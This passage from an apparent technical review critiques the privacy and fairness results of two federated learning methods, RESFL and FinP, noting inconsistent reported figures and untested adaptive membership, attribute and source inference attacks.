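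| | Detection score | Fairness gap | Membership attack, main results | Membership attack, appendix | Attribute attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.638 | 23.6 points | 33.4% | 62% | 44.3% |
| FairFed, as modified | 0.701 | 25.6 points | 44.1% | 64% | 52.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.461 | 28.8 points | 23.6% | 59% | 26.3% |
| RESFL | 0.665 | 19.6 points | 20.9% | 57% | 18.3% |

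The main membership inference results are all below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they can't support the claim that RESFL cuts the attack's success by 37%. An attack that is right 20.9% of the time becomes right 79.1% of the time if the attacker reverses every answer, so by these numbers RESFL would leak more than federated averaging. The appendix figures are more plausible and show a modest improvement, with the attack's success falling from 62% to 57%.

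The appendix also gives the share of members that the attack finds while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members: 12% for federated averaging, 9% with differential privacy and 7% for RESFL. But a privacy budget of ε = 1 should limit that share to about 2.7%. The noise may have been weaker than stated, or the attack may have told the two sets of photographs apart by something other than membership, as in the test on pet photographs. If the test set was small, the excess could also be due to chance.

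The fairness comparison has a similar problem. The RESFL paper reports the gap between the two groups' detection rates both as a difference and as a ratio, which is the difference divided by the higher rate. The higher rate is at most 1, so the ratio can't be smaller than the difference. For federated averaging, however, the paper gives 21.6 points for the ratio and 23.6 for the difference, so at least one is wrong. On the ratio, RESFL is slightly worse than federated averaging, at 22.9 points.

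The FairFed baseline is a modified version of Ezzeldin and colleagues' method. It gives more weight to clients with larger gaps between groups, whereas the original favours clients whose gap is close to the overall one.

### Two versions of the attribute probe

In RESFL's threat model, the server's operator carries out the attribute attack. For every layer of a client's update, the operator computes the size of the change, the balance between positive and negative changes, and where the largest changes lie. A small neural network, the probe, then predicts the sensitive attribute from these statistics. In RESFL's experiments, every client held all ten skin tones in the same proportions, so an update has no single skin tone to predict. The attack would be a useful test on phones whose owners each have one skin tone.

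Elsewhere the developers describe a probe that reads each detected person's skin tone from the detector's features. This task is well defined, but it tests the model, not the updates. They say the same score comes from both probes, so it is unclear what the fall from 44.3% to 18.3% means for a client's uploads.

Raising the weight of RESFL's adversary, which is meant to hide skin tone, a hundredfold cut the attribute attack's accuracy only from 18.3% to 16.6%, while the fairness gap grew from 19.6 to 41.5 points and the detection score fell to 0.584. In one run without the adversary, the attack's reported accuracy was 14.3%, lower than for RESFL, but this may be a misprint for 44.3%, the figure for federated averaging.

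### Attackers who know the defence

FinP brings the clients' losses closer together, and the attack in its tests picks the client with the lowest loss. An operator who knew about the defence could measure each client's usual loss on similar public records, then look for the client whose loss on the target is unusually low for that client. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the models from all rounds, which would also strengthen the attack. The FinP paper tests neither change. Its membership attack is a better test in this respect, because it trains a new classifier in every round.

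RESFL trains new attackers after the defence is in place, which is good practice. But its attribute probe has two layers, like the adversary the detector was trained to fool, so a larger probe might recover more information about the attribute. Neither FinP nor RESFL tests the model-based attribute inference that worked best on regression.

### Who measures the exposure

In FinP, clients measure their own curvature and the server's operator, who is also the assumed attacker, ranks the results. FinP argues that the two numbers each client sends can't reveal its records. This is plausible, but the same numbers can help the operator choose which clients to attack.

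The clients must also be honest. In the RESFL example, the client with u = 0.67 could raise its weight from 25% to 55% by reporting 0. RESFL's clients need skin-tone labels for their own pictures, although the developers tested versions that group people without labels. Jung and colleagues' IFCA-MIR instead relies on the server, which measures each cluster's risk on its own data.

Secure aggregation would protect clients from the server operator more directly. Hu and colleagues note that source inference can't run in its current form when cryptography hides the individual updates. FinP's weighting could still work if each client multiplied its own update by its weight before masking it. FinP leaves cryptography to future work, and RESFL's server also sees every update.

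### Neither method covers personal models

FinP and RESFL both trained one global model for all clients. FinP's penalty is heaviest for the most unusual clients, the ones personalisation is meant to serve better. A federation that used Ditto could apply the penalty only to the copy of the model that each client uploads. Each client's personal model could then fit its data without the penalty, but FinP wouldn't protect that model from people who query it.

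Personal models also let people other than the server's operator attempt source inference. If several hospitals let outside doctors query their personal models, a doctor who has a patient's record, including the outcome the models predict, can compare the models' losses on that record and guess which hospital treated the patient.
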